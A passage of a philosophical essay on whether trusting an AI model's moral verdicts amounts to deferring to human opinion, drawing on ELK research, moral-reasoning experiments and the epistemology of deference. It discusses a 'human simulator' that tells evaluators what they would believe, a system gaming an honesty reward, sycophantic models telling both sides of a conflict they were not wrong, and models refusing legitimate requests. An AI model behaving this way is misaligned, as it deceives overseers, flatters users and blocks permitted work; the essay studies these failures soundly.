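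Suppose the cameras are monitoring a diamond. The developers train the model to answer "Is the diamond still there?", treating people's answers as correct. Training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the model's internal information indicates about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

If the people label every training example correctly, both systems match all the labels, so the labels can't be used to tell them apart. If a thief has taken the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. Collecting more labels from the same people doesn't help, because if the training set includes such a case, they will be fooled and training will penalise the direct translator for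 being right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable system, as the paper defines the term, will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. It also proves that training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside the training conditions.

Human moral ratings are also labels. A system trained on them could learn to predict moral opinion, like the human simulator, or to report what the morally relevant features of an act support, like the direct translator. The two systems give the same verdicts where people's ratings are right, but the predictor scores higher against the ratings where most people are wrong.

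The parallel is imperfect because whether the diamond is there doesn't depend on what anyone believes, whereas philosophers dispute whether moral questions have answers that are independent of all opinion. A model may also have no internal moral verdict to translate. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. Some of that evidence comes from patterns of internal activity that indicate whether a statement is true, but finding a pattern for factual truth doesn't show that there is one for moral truth.

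A human simulator's answers depend only on what a person could observe, so one failed proposal from this research was to reward a system whose answers also vary with the model's other internal information. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a system could get that reward without being honest. It could use the extra information as a source of random numbers to choose among answers a person would find plausible. Its answers would then vary with facts that people can't see, without revealing them. Moral verdicts could likewise depart from public opinion without following moral reasons any better.

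### Whether current models respond to reasons

Post-training also shapes the verdicts of current models, so they are almost certainly not mere predictors in the strict sense. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude on a constitution, a document about how the model should behave and why.

Lazar describes an experiment that suggests how much post-training matters. He and two colleagues gave models requests for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, along with requests that a model would be right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok seldom refused either kind. Claude and Google's Gemini were better at telling them apart. Public opinion about the rules was the same for every model, so it can't explain the differences. Lazar thinks the GPT models' refusals probably come from OpenAI's written specification for their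 behaviour.

But a refusal isn't quite a moral verdict, and training a model on stated values doesn't necessarily make it judge rather than predict. The model may only have learned to answer as the people who wrote its constitution would, in which case it still predicts opinion, but that of a much smaller group. Evidence that a model makes moral judgments would have to show that it responds to moral reasons.

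To look for such evidence, Kilov and colleagues asked six models and a group of ordinary people to analyse 12 published moral cases. For each case, the models and people had to pick out the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks, and four did better at picking out the relevant features. The human answers they compared were the best of several for each case, which makes the result more impressive.

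The researchers suspected that published cases make the task too easy, because the people who wrote them have already removed most irrelevant details. In a second experiment, they used 12 new cases with fewer morally loaded words and more irrelevant details. Three of the six models were now worse than ordinary people at picking out the relevant features, and none was better.

Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and the raters judged their answers no better than other people's. Philosophers may be no better at analysing such cases, or the raters, who were members of the public, may have chosen whatever sounded right to them. If they did, the experiment again measured popular opinion, this time about reasoning.

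The models in that study are now old. Lazar, who co-wrote it, reports a different result from a larger test. He and his colleagues generated 1,000 cases and added irrelevant details, unrelated chat or deliberate distractions. The models still identified largely the same morally relevant features, and the additions badly affected only a very small model. Lazar concedes that the test may not be hard enough to reveal differences between good models.

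In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) make a stronger case for the models. They used MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria, such as whether an analysis considers everyone affected. Leading models' analyses had met only about 60% to 75% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar thought this might be because nobody puts every relevant consideration into a single answer, so they asked the models to write criteria themselves, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, the criteria written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' criteria.

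The models' criteria also included points that were missing from the philosophers'. Across 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 of these points and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers' criteria, a ratio of 2.26. However, nearly 60% of the models' extra points were about practical advice, framing or admitting uncertainty, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of these may not count as moral considerations. Without those categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4. The models still had more extra points than the philosophers about duties, rights and autonomy (397 against 237), but slightly fewer about consequences (878 against 917).

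Small models did almost as well as large ones. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2% of the philosophers' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Llama's own analyses met only 53.5% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have learned most of the relevant considerations. Alternatively, many criteria may suit almost any dilemma, so a long enough list would capture most of them.

Even if the lists are as good as they look, they could be predictions of what a philosopher would list. Models are trained on a lot of moral philosophy, so a model could do well on this task by prediction, without any item on its list affecting its verdict. Zhu and Lazar say their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

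Julia Haas and colleagues called this difficulty the facsimile problem in a 2026 *Nature* paper. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises it as the concern that a model may copy the outward form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments behind it. Good answers, even with good explanations, therefore can't rule out that models are mere predictors, though the problem doesn't show that they are.

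Haas and colleagues recommend tests that a model would probably fail if it only predicted opinion. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news outlet that interviewed one of them, the philosopher Joshua May, the tests should use unfamiliar cases in which the expected answer is hard to guess. They should also vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie is part of planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A model that responds to reasons should change its verdict when the party is added but not when the day changes.

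### Verdicts that follow neither opinion nor reasons

Several studies have found that models change their verdicts when neither public opinion nor the morally relevant facts have changed. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported one such pattern in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They compared models' decisions and advice in moral dilemmas with people's decisions, and found that the models had a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing even when acting would do more good. This difference departs from majority opinion, but it isn't obviously a mistake, since many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

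Most of the models were also biased toward answering "no", so their advice could flip depending on whether the question was about acting or holding back. This bias is much harder to defend, and people didn't show it. Comparisons of models with and without fine-tuning suggest that both biases come from post-training.

Wording had even larger effects when Libert and colleagues had nine leading models make decisions. In one scenario, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests it should act at once. The researchers wrote five versions of each of three scenarios, keeping every morally relevant feature and every number the same, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. In the most extreme case, rewording changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points.

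Madur found much more stable verdicts with paraphrased dilemmas, but those models judged a described case, while Libert's acted in one. Libert and colleagues also chose scenarios in which both options were defensible, so a small change could alter the decision. Even so, a paraphrase should not reverse the answer of a good predictor of opinion or a good judge of the act.

The models' preferences are not fully consistent either. Lazar and two colleagues wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that describe steadily better outcomes. When asked directly, the models put the versions in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had the models choose between each version and various unrelated statements, and scored how consistently the better versions won more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a base model scored 10%. Post-training seems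 to make a model's preferences much more coherent.

Flattery is a more predictable influence. In a 2025 paper on what they call social sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues gave models posts from the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues used, choosing ones where the commenters had blamed the poster. The models often told the poster that the behaviour was fine. Cheng and colleagues also presented conflicts from each side in turn, and in about half of the cases the models told both people that they were not in the wrong. Being more lenient than the commenters may explain some of these answers, since sometimes nobody is to blame, but probably not the ones where one person clearly was.

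The same problem could arise when someone asks about reading a partner's messages out of suspicion. If the person who read them wants reassurance, the model may call it understandable. If the partner asks about the same incident, the model may call it a violation. At least one of those answers misstates what most people would say, unless most people would also adjust their answer to suit the asker, and a judgment of the act shouldn't depend on who is asking.

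### Comparing the prediction with the verdict

One way to find out whether a model is only relaying opinion is to ask it for both a prediction ("What percentage of US adults would say this is wrong?") and a verdict ("Is this wrong?"). It is best to ask in separate conversations, so that the first answer doesn't influence the second, and to check the prediction against a poll if there is one.

The test needs acts on which majority opinion and the balance of reasons could differ. Murder would not work, because a predictor and a judge would both condemn it. Better candidates are practices that most people accept without much thought, or cases where the public lacks an important fact.

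For example, a model might predict that most US adults would call eating factory-farmed meat acceptable. If the model also calls it acceptable, and its verdicts match its predictions on many other acts, it may well be merely predicting opinion, although a judge who usually agreed with the majority would produce the same pattern. If the model calls it wrong, it isn't simply predicting majority opinion among US adults.

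It might still be predicting the opinion of some other group, such as philosophers or the people who write about farming online. Or it might be flattering an asker who seems to be vegetarian. To narrow this down, one can change one thing at a time and ask again:

| What changes | Mere predictor | Judge of the act | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new survey shows that opinion has reversed | Verdict reverses | Little or no change | No change |
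| A morally important fact emerges that the public doesn't know | No change | Verdict may change | No change |
| The question comes from the other side of the dispute | No change | No change | Verdict reverses |

These patterns are idealised, and a real model may show a mixture of them. The survey in the first row has to cover the group whose opinion the model is predicting, which may not be the general public. A judge might also change its verdict slightly in response to the survey, since a change in opinion can be evidence that the old view was mistaken. Before making any of these changes, one should reword the original question several times, because if the verdict changes with the wording, the other comparisons won't mean much.

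The system hardest to distinguish from a moral judge would be one that predicts what people would say if they knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully about them. It would respond to new facts and ignore a survey of careless opinions, just as a good judge would. Its verdicts would still be predictions, but of opinions that perhaps nobody holds yet.

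## Whether relying on the prediction is relying on people

According to the reliance premise, anyone who relies on a prediction of people's opinion relies on those people. A pharmacist who only reads out a prescription stands in for the doctor, but if the pharmacist also notices a dangerous dose and corrects it, the patient relies partly on the pharmacist. Probability theory can distinguish these cases exactly, for models as well as for people.

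### What makes a model a pure proxy

Let M be the moral fact, here whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages in secret. Let H be what people think about it and A the model's output. Anyone who doubts that moral facts exist can take M to be the answer the asker would reach with full information and plenty of thought.

A fact screens off a source when the source adds no further evidence for someone who already knows the fact. The model is a pure proxy for people when H screens off A from M:

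P(M | H, A) = P(M | H)

If a model merely predicts human opinion, its verdicts depend only on what people would say. Someone who already knew exactly what people think would therefore learn nothing more about right and wrong from the model.

A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what a pure proxy can offer. It concerns mutual information, I(M; H), which is the average amount, in bits, by which learning H reduces uncertainty about M. If H screens off A from M, then

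I(M; A) ≤ I(M; H)

In words, the model's output carries no more information about whether the act is wrong than people's opinions do. The proof takes a few lines. The information that H and A jointly carry about M equals what H carries plus what A adds to it. It also equals what A carries plus what H adds to that:

I(M; H) + I(M; A | H) = I(M; A) + I(M; H | A)

Screening off means that A adds no information about M once H is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so I(M; A) can't be larger than I(M; H).

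Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose the asker begins with a probability of 0.5 that the act is wrong. A majority condemns such an act with probability 0.8 if it is wrong and 0.3 if it isn't. The model predicts the majority view correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the act is wrong. If the asker learns that a majority condemns the act, Bayes' theorem gives

P(wrong | majority condemns) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

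If the asker has only the model's output, the model's mistakes come in too. It outputs "wrong" with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77 if the act is wrong, and 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32 if it isn't. The result is

P(wrong | model outputs "wrong") = 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.32) ≈ 0.71

So the asker loses very little by consulting the model instead of a perfect poll. The poll provides about 0.19 bits of information and the model about 0.15. Once the asker sees the poll, the probability becomes 0.73 if a majority condemns the act and 0.22 if it doesn't, whatever the model answered. A better model would bring the asker closer to those two figures, but even a perfect one couldn't move the probability beyond them if it is a pure proxy.

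The model's errors don't make it a partly independent source, even though they keep it from simply repeating the public. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" of another person if they are just as likely to follow that person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. He proves that agreement from such a follower adds no evidence to the original opinion, even if the follower goes along only 80% or 40% of the time. The model in the example is a non-discriminating reflector of the public, because it mispredicts the majority equally often whether the act is wrong or not.

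Often nobody has run the poll, and H is what people would say if asked. The arithmetic stays the same, because a correct prediction of the poll's result is as good evidence as the poll would have been. But people who have never thought about an act may answer carelessly, and then both the poll and the prediction are weaker evidence than you would calculate from 0.8 and 0.3.

### Why a proxy can be better evidence than a friend

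The inequality compares the model with the opinion of the whole population. The person asking seldom knows that opinion, but can usually ask a few friends.

Suppose opinion on the act splits 70–30, but the asker doesn't know which way. One randomly chosen person shares the majority view 70% of the time, so hearing that person condemn the act raises the asker's probability that it is wrong from 0.5 to only about 0.60. If most of three randomly chosen people condemn it, the probability rises to 0.63. The asker would have to consult 15 randomly chosen people to identify the majority view as reliably as the model does, and few askers have 15 friends they would consult about a partner's phone. Friends also aren't a random sample, since people tend to pick friends who think as they do.

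A pure proxy for people can therefore be better evidence than any person the asker could reach. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used data from 555 US participants, who rated from 0 to 9 how appropriate everyday behaviours are in particular situations, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. Four models predicted the average rating for each of 555 combinations of behaviour and situation. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Claude Sonnet 4, the least accurate of the four, was closer than 96% of participants when its predictions were rounded to whole numbers.

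The models predicted the average rating, while the participants gave their own. This makes the comparison unfair to the participants as a test of social understanding, but it is the right one for someone choosing between a model's prediction and a friend's opinion. A bigger limitation is that the participants rated what is socially appropriate, and plenty of inappropriate behaviour isn't morally wrong.

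That GPT-4.5 outperformed all 555 participants is also less impressive than it sounds, because individual ratings vary so much that almost anyone's are a poor guide to the average. Each average in the study comes from about 40 ratings, with a typical standard error of 0.32, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points for individual ratings. If so, one person's rating lies about 1.6 points from the average, and the mean of six people's ratings lies about 0.66 points from it. GPT-4.5's average error was 0.68, so on this rough estimate it predicted the average about as well as the mean of six people's ratings would.

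Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) calculated a figure of this kind more carefully in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They had eight models play the role of many different Americans and answer 385 survey questions on topics such as politics, science and health. Using more simulated answers narrows the range of plausible values for the true average, but the range narrows around the model's own average, which may be wrong. The researchers therefore looked for the largest number of simulated answers at which the range still contained the real average for nearly all the questions, and used it to estimate how many real respondents each model was worth. GPT-4o did best, at about 58. When the models simulated pupils' answers to maths questions, the estimates were about 20 or lower.

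The gap between six and 58 partly reflects different questions and methods, so neither number will apply exactly to moral verdicts or to newer models. Both suggest that a model is better evidence of public opinion than a friend but worse than a proper survey. A random poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. On looking through a partner's phone, the Pew survey is much better evidence than a model with that accuracy, but most acts have no such survey.

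Huang and colleagues point out that collecting more simulated answers reduces random noise but not the model's bias. Asking a model the same question a thousand times is therefore not equivalent to polling a thousand people. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) warns that synthetic answers may distort minority views, and that people may mistake these answers for evidence about a real population.

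### Other routes to the verdict

So far the reliance premise looks sound, at least as a claim about evidence, because relying on a pure proxy is relying on people, with some loss. But the premise covers only models whose verdicts bear on the act solely through people's moral opinions.

Besides moral opinions, training text contains facts about what acts lead to and arguments about why they matter. Suppose psychologists had found that secretly reading a partner's messages nearly always makes suspicion worse, but few people had heard of the finding. A model trained on their papers could judge the act more harshly because of the finding, even though public opinion hadn't changed. The model would still depend on people, in this case the psychologists, but it would depend on what they discovered and not necessarily on their moral views.

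The data processing inequality still applies, but with the model's training data and the conversation in place of H. The model's output can't carry more information about M than those two sources do together. This limit is much looser, because everything people have written contains far more information about an act than the majority's verdict does.

The inequality also doesn't account for the effort of extracting information. A solved sudoku carries no more information than the puzzle, but it is useful to someone who couldn't solve it. Similarly, a model might draw a moral conclusion that most people have missed, even though it follows from facts and principles they accept. It is unsettled whether current models weigh considerations this way or only reproduce the conclusions of people who did.

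A model's verdict can also reflect its developers' values, through post-training, or what the asker hopes to hear, through flattery. Developers may have thought harder than most people about the values they train into a model, or they may be mistaken. The asker's hopes are usually poor evidence of what is right.

These influences can make a verdict better or worse evidence than public opinion, depending on when they make the model disagree with it. With the numbers above, the majority is right about 75% of acts. The table compares three imaginary models that each match the majority on about 91% of acts.

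| Model departs from the majority in | P(wrong), given that the model outputs "wrong" | P(wrong), if a poll also shows that the majority accepts the act |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of cases where the majority is right, 20% where it is mistaken | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 9% of cases, whether the majority is right or mistaken | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 10% of cases where the majority is right, 5% where it is mistaken | 0.67 | 0.13 |

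The top-row model is better evidence than a perfect poll, which gave 0.73, although it predicts opinion less accurately than the 95% model. When it condemns an act that the majority accepts, the asker should take the disagreement seriously. The middle-row model is a pure proxy, so its disagreement with a reliable poll shows only that it mispredicted opinion. When the bottom-row model disagrees with the majority, the asker should become more confident that the majority is right.

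All three would get the same score on a test of how often they match majority opinion, because the test doesn't record where the majority is mistaken.

### More information or better judgment

A source can deserve deference because it has more information than you or because it is better at evaluating what the information supports. The philosopher Ned Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, called the first kind of source a database expert and the second an analyst expert. A colleague who has read the whole case file is a database expert. A detective who has seen only the evidence you have, but is better at working out what it implies, is an analyst expert.

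A mere predictor can be a database expert about opinion, since its training covers far more of what people have written than any friend could read. It provides nothing about the act itself beyond that opinion. A model that also considers little-known facts is a database expert about the act. To be an analyst expert, it would have to be good at judging how much each fact matters. Models seem to be better at supplying information than at analyzing it, since in Zhu and Lazar's study they could list more of the relevant considerations than they used.

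The distinction matters because the asker usually has the better database on their own life. They know whether the partner has lied before, and whether they are afraid. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) describes what to do when an adviser has good judgment but lacks something you know. In its example, a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 5% because she doesn't know that you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or ignore her. If X is your extra information and P′ stands for her probabilities, your probability of rain should be P′(rain | X).

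If a human adviser lacked relevant information, you may have to guess what they would have said with it. With a chatbot, you can add the information and ask again. How much this helps depends on how well the model responds to the new details, and Sauter and Schirmer's results suggest that models don't always respond to details as people do. A model may therefore have good information about general moral opinion but analyze the asker's own case poorly.

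Elga thinks complete deference to anyone's judgment is rarely reasonable. If a weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that something had gone wrong with her. Moral verdicts can fail in the same way, as when GPT-4o-mini condemned running in a marathon. The asker can catch such an error only by keeping some moral views of their own to compare the verdict with.

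### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even if the model's verdict is good evidence, the asker still has to decide what to do with their own reasons. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) describes two ways to treat an AI system that is better placed than its user to answer some type of question. On the pre-emptive view, the system's output replaces the user's own reasons, while on the total evidence view it counts as a weighty reason alongside them.

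The case for pre-emption rests on track records. If a source is right more often than you are, mixing your own judgment into its answers seems likely to make them worse. Suppose a model's moral verdicts are right 75% of the time and the asker's are right 65% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the asker should go with the model, and both views lead to the same answer.

They lead to different levels of confidence, though. With equal prior odds, an asker who discards their own judgment will be 75% confident in the model's verdict. One who takes it into account will be about 62% confident, which could matter a good deal if acting on the verdict means ending a relationship. If a friend who is also right 65% of the time, again independently, agrees with the asker, the combined evidence slightly favours their view, at about 53%. An asker who had already discarded their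 own judgment would weigh only the friend's judgment against the model's and would wrongly stay with the model.

Pre-emption does no harm when the model's output screens off the asker's own reasons. Call those reasons R. The condition is

P(M | A, R) = P(M | A)

If the asker's only reason is a vague impression that most people disapprove, an accurate prediction of public opinion probably makes that impression redundant. But if the reason is that their partner has threatened them, and they haven't told the model, the output can't reflect the threat.

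Lange's reasons for rejecting pre-emption apply with some force here. Users may assume that a system with an impressive record has already considered everything they know. Those who get their information through AI may also find it hard to notice when the AI is misleading them. And someone who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained output may end up with no reasons. Chatbots do give explanations, which helps with this last worry if the explanation reflects what actually produced the verdict.

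His alternative is to defer by default except in four kinds of case: when the question falls outside the area in which people have validated the system, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, and when the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered. Despite its name, this is closer to pre-emption with exceptions than to weighing every reason each time. For moral questions, however, the exceptions apply in most cases, because askers nearly always know something relevant that they haven't typed in.

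The condition about validation is even harder to meet. Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify for default deference, and his best candidates are narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical testing. Doctors can check these systems' readings against what they later find in the patient, but researchers have no such check for moral verdicts. A good record of matching human opinion supports deferring to a model about what most people would say, but it supports deferring about right and wrong only as far as public opinion is a good guide to them.

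Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes strong from weak deference to experts. He argues that only weak deference suits English courts, or any other setting where people can publicly justify relying on an expert. A school or hospital ethics committee that used a model would be in such a setting, because it has to justify its decisions to others. If a decision harmed someone, it would be a poor answer to tell them that the model's verdict had replaced the committee's own reasons.

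### Counting the same opinion twice

Treating the model's verdict as one reason among others risks counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the asker consults a model, looks up a poll and talks to a friend, and all three point to "wrong". Their agreement feels like strong confirmation even though all three may reflect the same evidence.

The strength of a piece of evidence is the ratio of how likely it is if the act is wrong to how likely it is if the act isn't. In the running example, that ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, for the poll, and 0.77 / 0.32, or about 2.4, for the model. For a friend who is a random member of a population that splits 70–30, it is about 1.5. An asker who treats the sources as independent will multiply the three ratios and get about 9.5. If the asker started with a probability of 0.5 that the act is wrong, they will raise it to 0.90.

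The correct figure is 0.73, the same as for the poll alone. The model's verdict and the friend's opinion are evidence about the act only because they indicate what the majority thinks, and the poll has already shown that. Without the poll, the friend's opinion would be a further clue to the majority view, but adding it to the model's verdict would raise the probability only from 0.71 to 0.72.

Goldman illustrates the mistake with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as he is. The same goes for a rumour you hear from four people who all accepted it uncritically. Another person's agreement adds support only if that person might have avoided the belief if it were false, even though the others held it. This can happen if they reached their view by a separate route, as a second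 eyewitness does, or if they heard the others' reasons, looked for objections and found that the objections failed.

By this test, a friend who repeats what everybody says adds almost nothing to a poll. A friend adds much more if they once found out that a partner had been reading their messages and have thought about why it hurt. If a friend got the answer from the same chatbot, they provide no independent evidence, like the guru's followers.

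Consulting a second model provides only a limited check, because two models that agree may both be wrong about public opinion in the same way. Strimling and colleagues found that their four models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. For instance, all four overestimated how appropriate people find kissing at the movies.

Some of the overlap between sources is hard to see. The model may have learned from articles reporting the same poll that the asker looks up. The asker's sense that snooping is wrong probably comes from the same culture that produced the training text, so a matching verdict from the model is weaker confirmation than it seems.

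One way to reduce double counting is to ask each source for its reasons as well as its verdict. A reason the asker hadn't considered can be new evidence even when it comes from the tenth source to give the same verdict. Goldman argues that a small group of reliable, independent people can outweigh a larger group who follow one another, so counting verdicts alone can mislead. The model's answer, the poll responses and two friends' replies might all give the same reason for calling the act wrong, that "it's a breach of trust". If a third friend then points out that the partner has been threatening the asker, that friend's view may deserve more weight than the other four together.

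## What a predicted opinion lacks that a person's advice has

A prediction of public opinion can be better evidence than a friend's opinion. Yet someone who would happily take a friend's advice about a partner's phone may feel uneasy about taking a model's, and that unease may be justified. A friend usually has reasons for the advice and has to answer for it if it turns out badly. A vote can also settle a group's decision, which evidence about the members' opinions can't do.

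### Reasons

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. A user unsure whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs the suffering of an animal can type in the question and get the answer. Few people mind depending on a map app, but depending on Google Morals seems wrong to many, including Howell, even if moral questions have true answers and the app reliably gives them.

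Howell argues that doubts about the source can't fully explain this unease. If amnesia erased your moral beliefs, it would seem odd to readopt the view that abortion is wrong because you learned you once held it, even though you have no special reason to distrust your former self. It would also seem odd to adopt a belief because a future brain scanner had found it in someone else's head, although the person scanned has no chance to lie. The scanner resembles a model that predicts opinion, since both supply a view that nobody has stated. If we still feel uneasy in the scanner case, the risk of deception isn't the only cause.

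How uneasy we should be about deference depends on what the person is missing. Howell sees little wrong with trusting someone who knows more about how much animals suffer. He finds it more troubling to have a priest weigh your own values for you, and most troubling to take from the priest a value you didn't hold. An asker who cares about both honesty and privacy, but can't tell which matters more in this case, is like the person who has the priest weigh their values. An asker who has to learn from a chatbot that privacy matters is like the person who takes a new value from the priest, which is the more troubling case.

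Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, argues that the unease arises because a bare verdict doesn't convey why an act is wrong. Someone who understands why can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, and work out the verdict from the reasons or the reasons from the verdict. They can also do this for similar cases. An asker told only that an act is "wrong" may be unable to say whether it is also wrong to track a partner's location or read a thirteen-year-old daughter's messages.

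Hills thinks deference also deprives an action of moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, perhaps from good motives, but he isn't responding to what makes it right. Sarah McGrath discussed the same problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), where "pure" means that the person deferring lacks moral insight, not just facts. In a 2011 paper, she used the unease about such deference to challenge moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. We readily defer to others about geography, so if there are moral facts of the same kind, it is puzzling that deferring about them seems much stranger.

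The unease is just as much a problem for the opposite view, that an act is wrong simply because most people disapprove of it. If that were true, an accurate predictor of opinion would be an expert on right and wrong, and deferring to it should feel no stranger than looking up a price.

Howell rejects part of Hills's account. He argues that a girl who learns from her priest that lying is wrong may later tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. He also describes Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and has the appropriate feelings about it, but is bad at explaining why. She lacks much of what Hills calls understanding, yet we admire her. Howell thinks the trouble with deference is that the new belief may come without the feelings and motives that usually go with it, and so stay disconnected from the person's character. Hills replies that this can happen however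 one forms a belief. Someone can "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to anything else they think.

### The case for deferring anyway

These objections concern what deference does to the person who defers, but refusing to defer can also put other people at risk. Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, argued that, other things being equal, we have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, so deferring to a better judge is sometimes morally required. If the asker has good grounds to think a friend judges such matters better, ignoring the friend makes the asker more likely to wrong the partner, who never agreed to bear that risk for the sake of the asker's independence of mind.

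Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that people take moral advice all the time and nobody finds it disturbing. In one of her examples, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money, so they consult a friend whose judgment they trust. They have good reason to do this, because they stand to gain from one of the answers and thinking harder might only help them rationalise it. A jealous person who wants to read a partner's messages is in much the same position.

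Sliwa has another explanation for the cases that do disturb us. In one, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should save a drowning child if it would ruin his new suit. The disturbing part is that he doesn't know. Since he doesn't, phoning is better than trusting his own judgment.

Sreenivasan (2015), in *A Plea for Moral Deference*, sees nothing objectionable in accepting advice from someone who knows the answer when you don't. In his example, a man with a tiny apartment has to put up a poor cousin and can't tell whether generosity requires him to pay for a hotel. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, and she tells him that a friend's couch is perfectly good. He accepts this simply because she is reliable. Sreenivasan argues that even if everyone is equally able to learn about morality, some people have learned more than others, often because they are older.

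These arguments show that deferring can be the right choice, but something may still be missing afterwards. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, agrees with Enoch that refusing to defer can be reckless, but distinguishes forming a moral belief on someone's word from keeping it on that basis. If you tell me that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, and 20 years later I still believe it only because you said so, that is disappointing in a way it wouldn't be for a fact about the foxes' mating habits. This seems right to me from common experience, and it removes much of the conflict between the two sides. The asker can leave the phone alone tonight on a friend's word, but should think about the question later.

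### What a mere predictor has in place of reasons

Gina is worth consulting because she can tell what generosity requires, whereas a mere predictor's only ground for outputting "wrong" is that people would say so. Sliwa notes that the couple's question about the wedding money could be psychological, if they only want to know whether the richer parents would be upset. A mere predictor can answer only psychological questions like that one.

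An asker who doesn't know that the model is predicting public opinion mistakes its answer for advice. One who does know relies on the model only for a fact, as they would on a map, and then decides whether to defer to the public about the phone. All the objections above apply to deferring to the public, but they also apply to deferring to a poll.

According to Enoch, our unease about moral deference is one instance of a wider unease about opaque evidence in moral matters. A prediction is opaque in this sense because it can indicate that an act is wrong without showing why. A friend's word is opaque in the same way if the friend won't explain it. If Enoch is right, the predictor compares badly only with advisers who give their reasons.

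A model can also predict the reasons people would give, and these may be all the asker needs. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish deferring to a speaker from seeing something for oneself after the speaker prompts it. In their example, a biologist's colleague jokes, as he always does, that she messed up the statistics in her new paper. She thinks back and realises that she did. The joke helped her although he didn't mean it. In the same way, a predicted remark about trust can help an asker see what is wrong with snooping.

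Predicted reasons are less useful when the asker has a follow-up question. Suppose seven people in ten condemn reading a partner's messages, five because it betrays the partner's trust and two because it exposes what the partner's friends wrote in confidence. A model that gives the most common reason will mention trust. If the asker adds that the partner has agreed to share passwords, that reason loses its force, but the concern about the friends remains because they agreed to nothing. A thoughtful adviser could consider both reasons and say which still applies. The model has to predict again how opinion would divide, and Russo and colleagues found that models tend to draw on a narrower range of values than people do.

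On controversial questions, a predictor may have an advantage over a single adviser. Sliwa thinks it is a mistake to settle whether eating meat is wrong by asking one generally reliable friend, because another equally reliable friend might have said the opposite. A model that accurately reported a 55–45 split would at least show the asker that opinion is divided.

### Who vouches for the verdict

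A friend who tells you that an act is wrong vouches for the claim. If the friend was careless, you can complain, ask for an explanation and expect an apology. Howell observes that when an adviser deliberately misleads someone, we hesitate to fully blame the person who deferred.

It is much harder to say who vouches for a prediction based on thousands of raters. Each rater vouched, at most, for one opinion about a briefly described act. The developers can vouch for the prediction's accuracy, as a polling company does for a poll. They are at fault if the model predicts that most people condemn an act that most accept, but not if the public is mistaken about the act. So someone vouches for the claim that people would call the act wrong, but perhaps nobody vouches for the claim that it is wrong. A company whose chatbot presents the prediction as advice has a weaker excuse, since it invites users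 to rely on the second claim.

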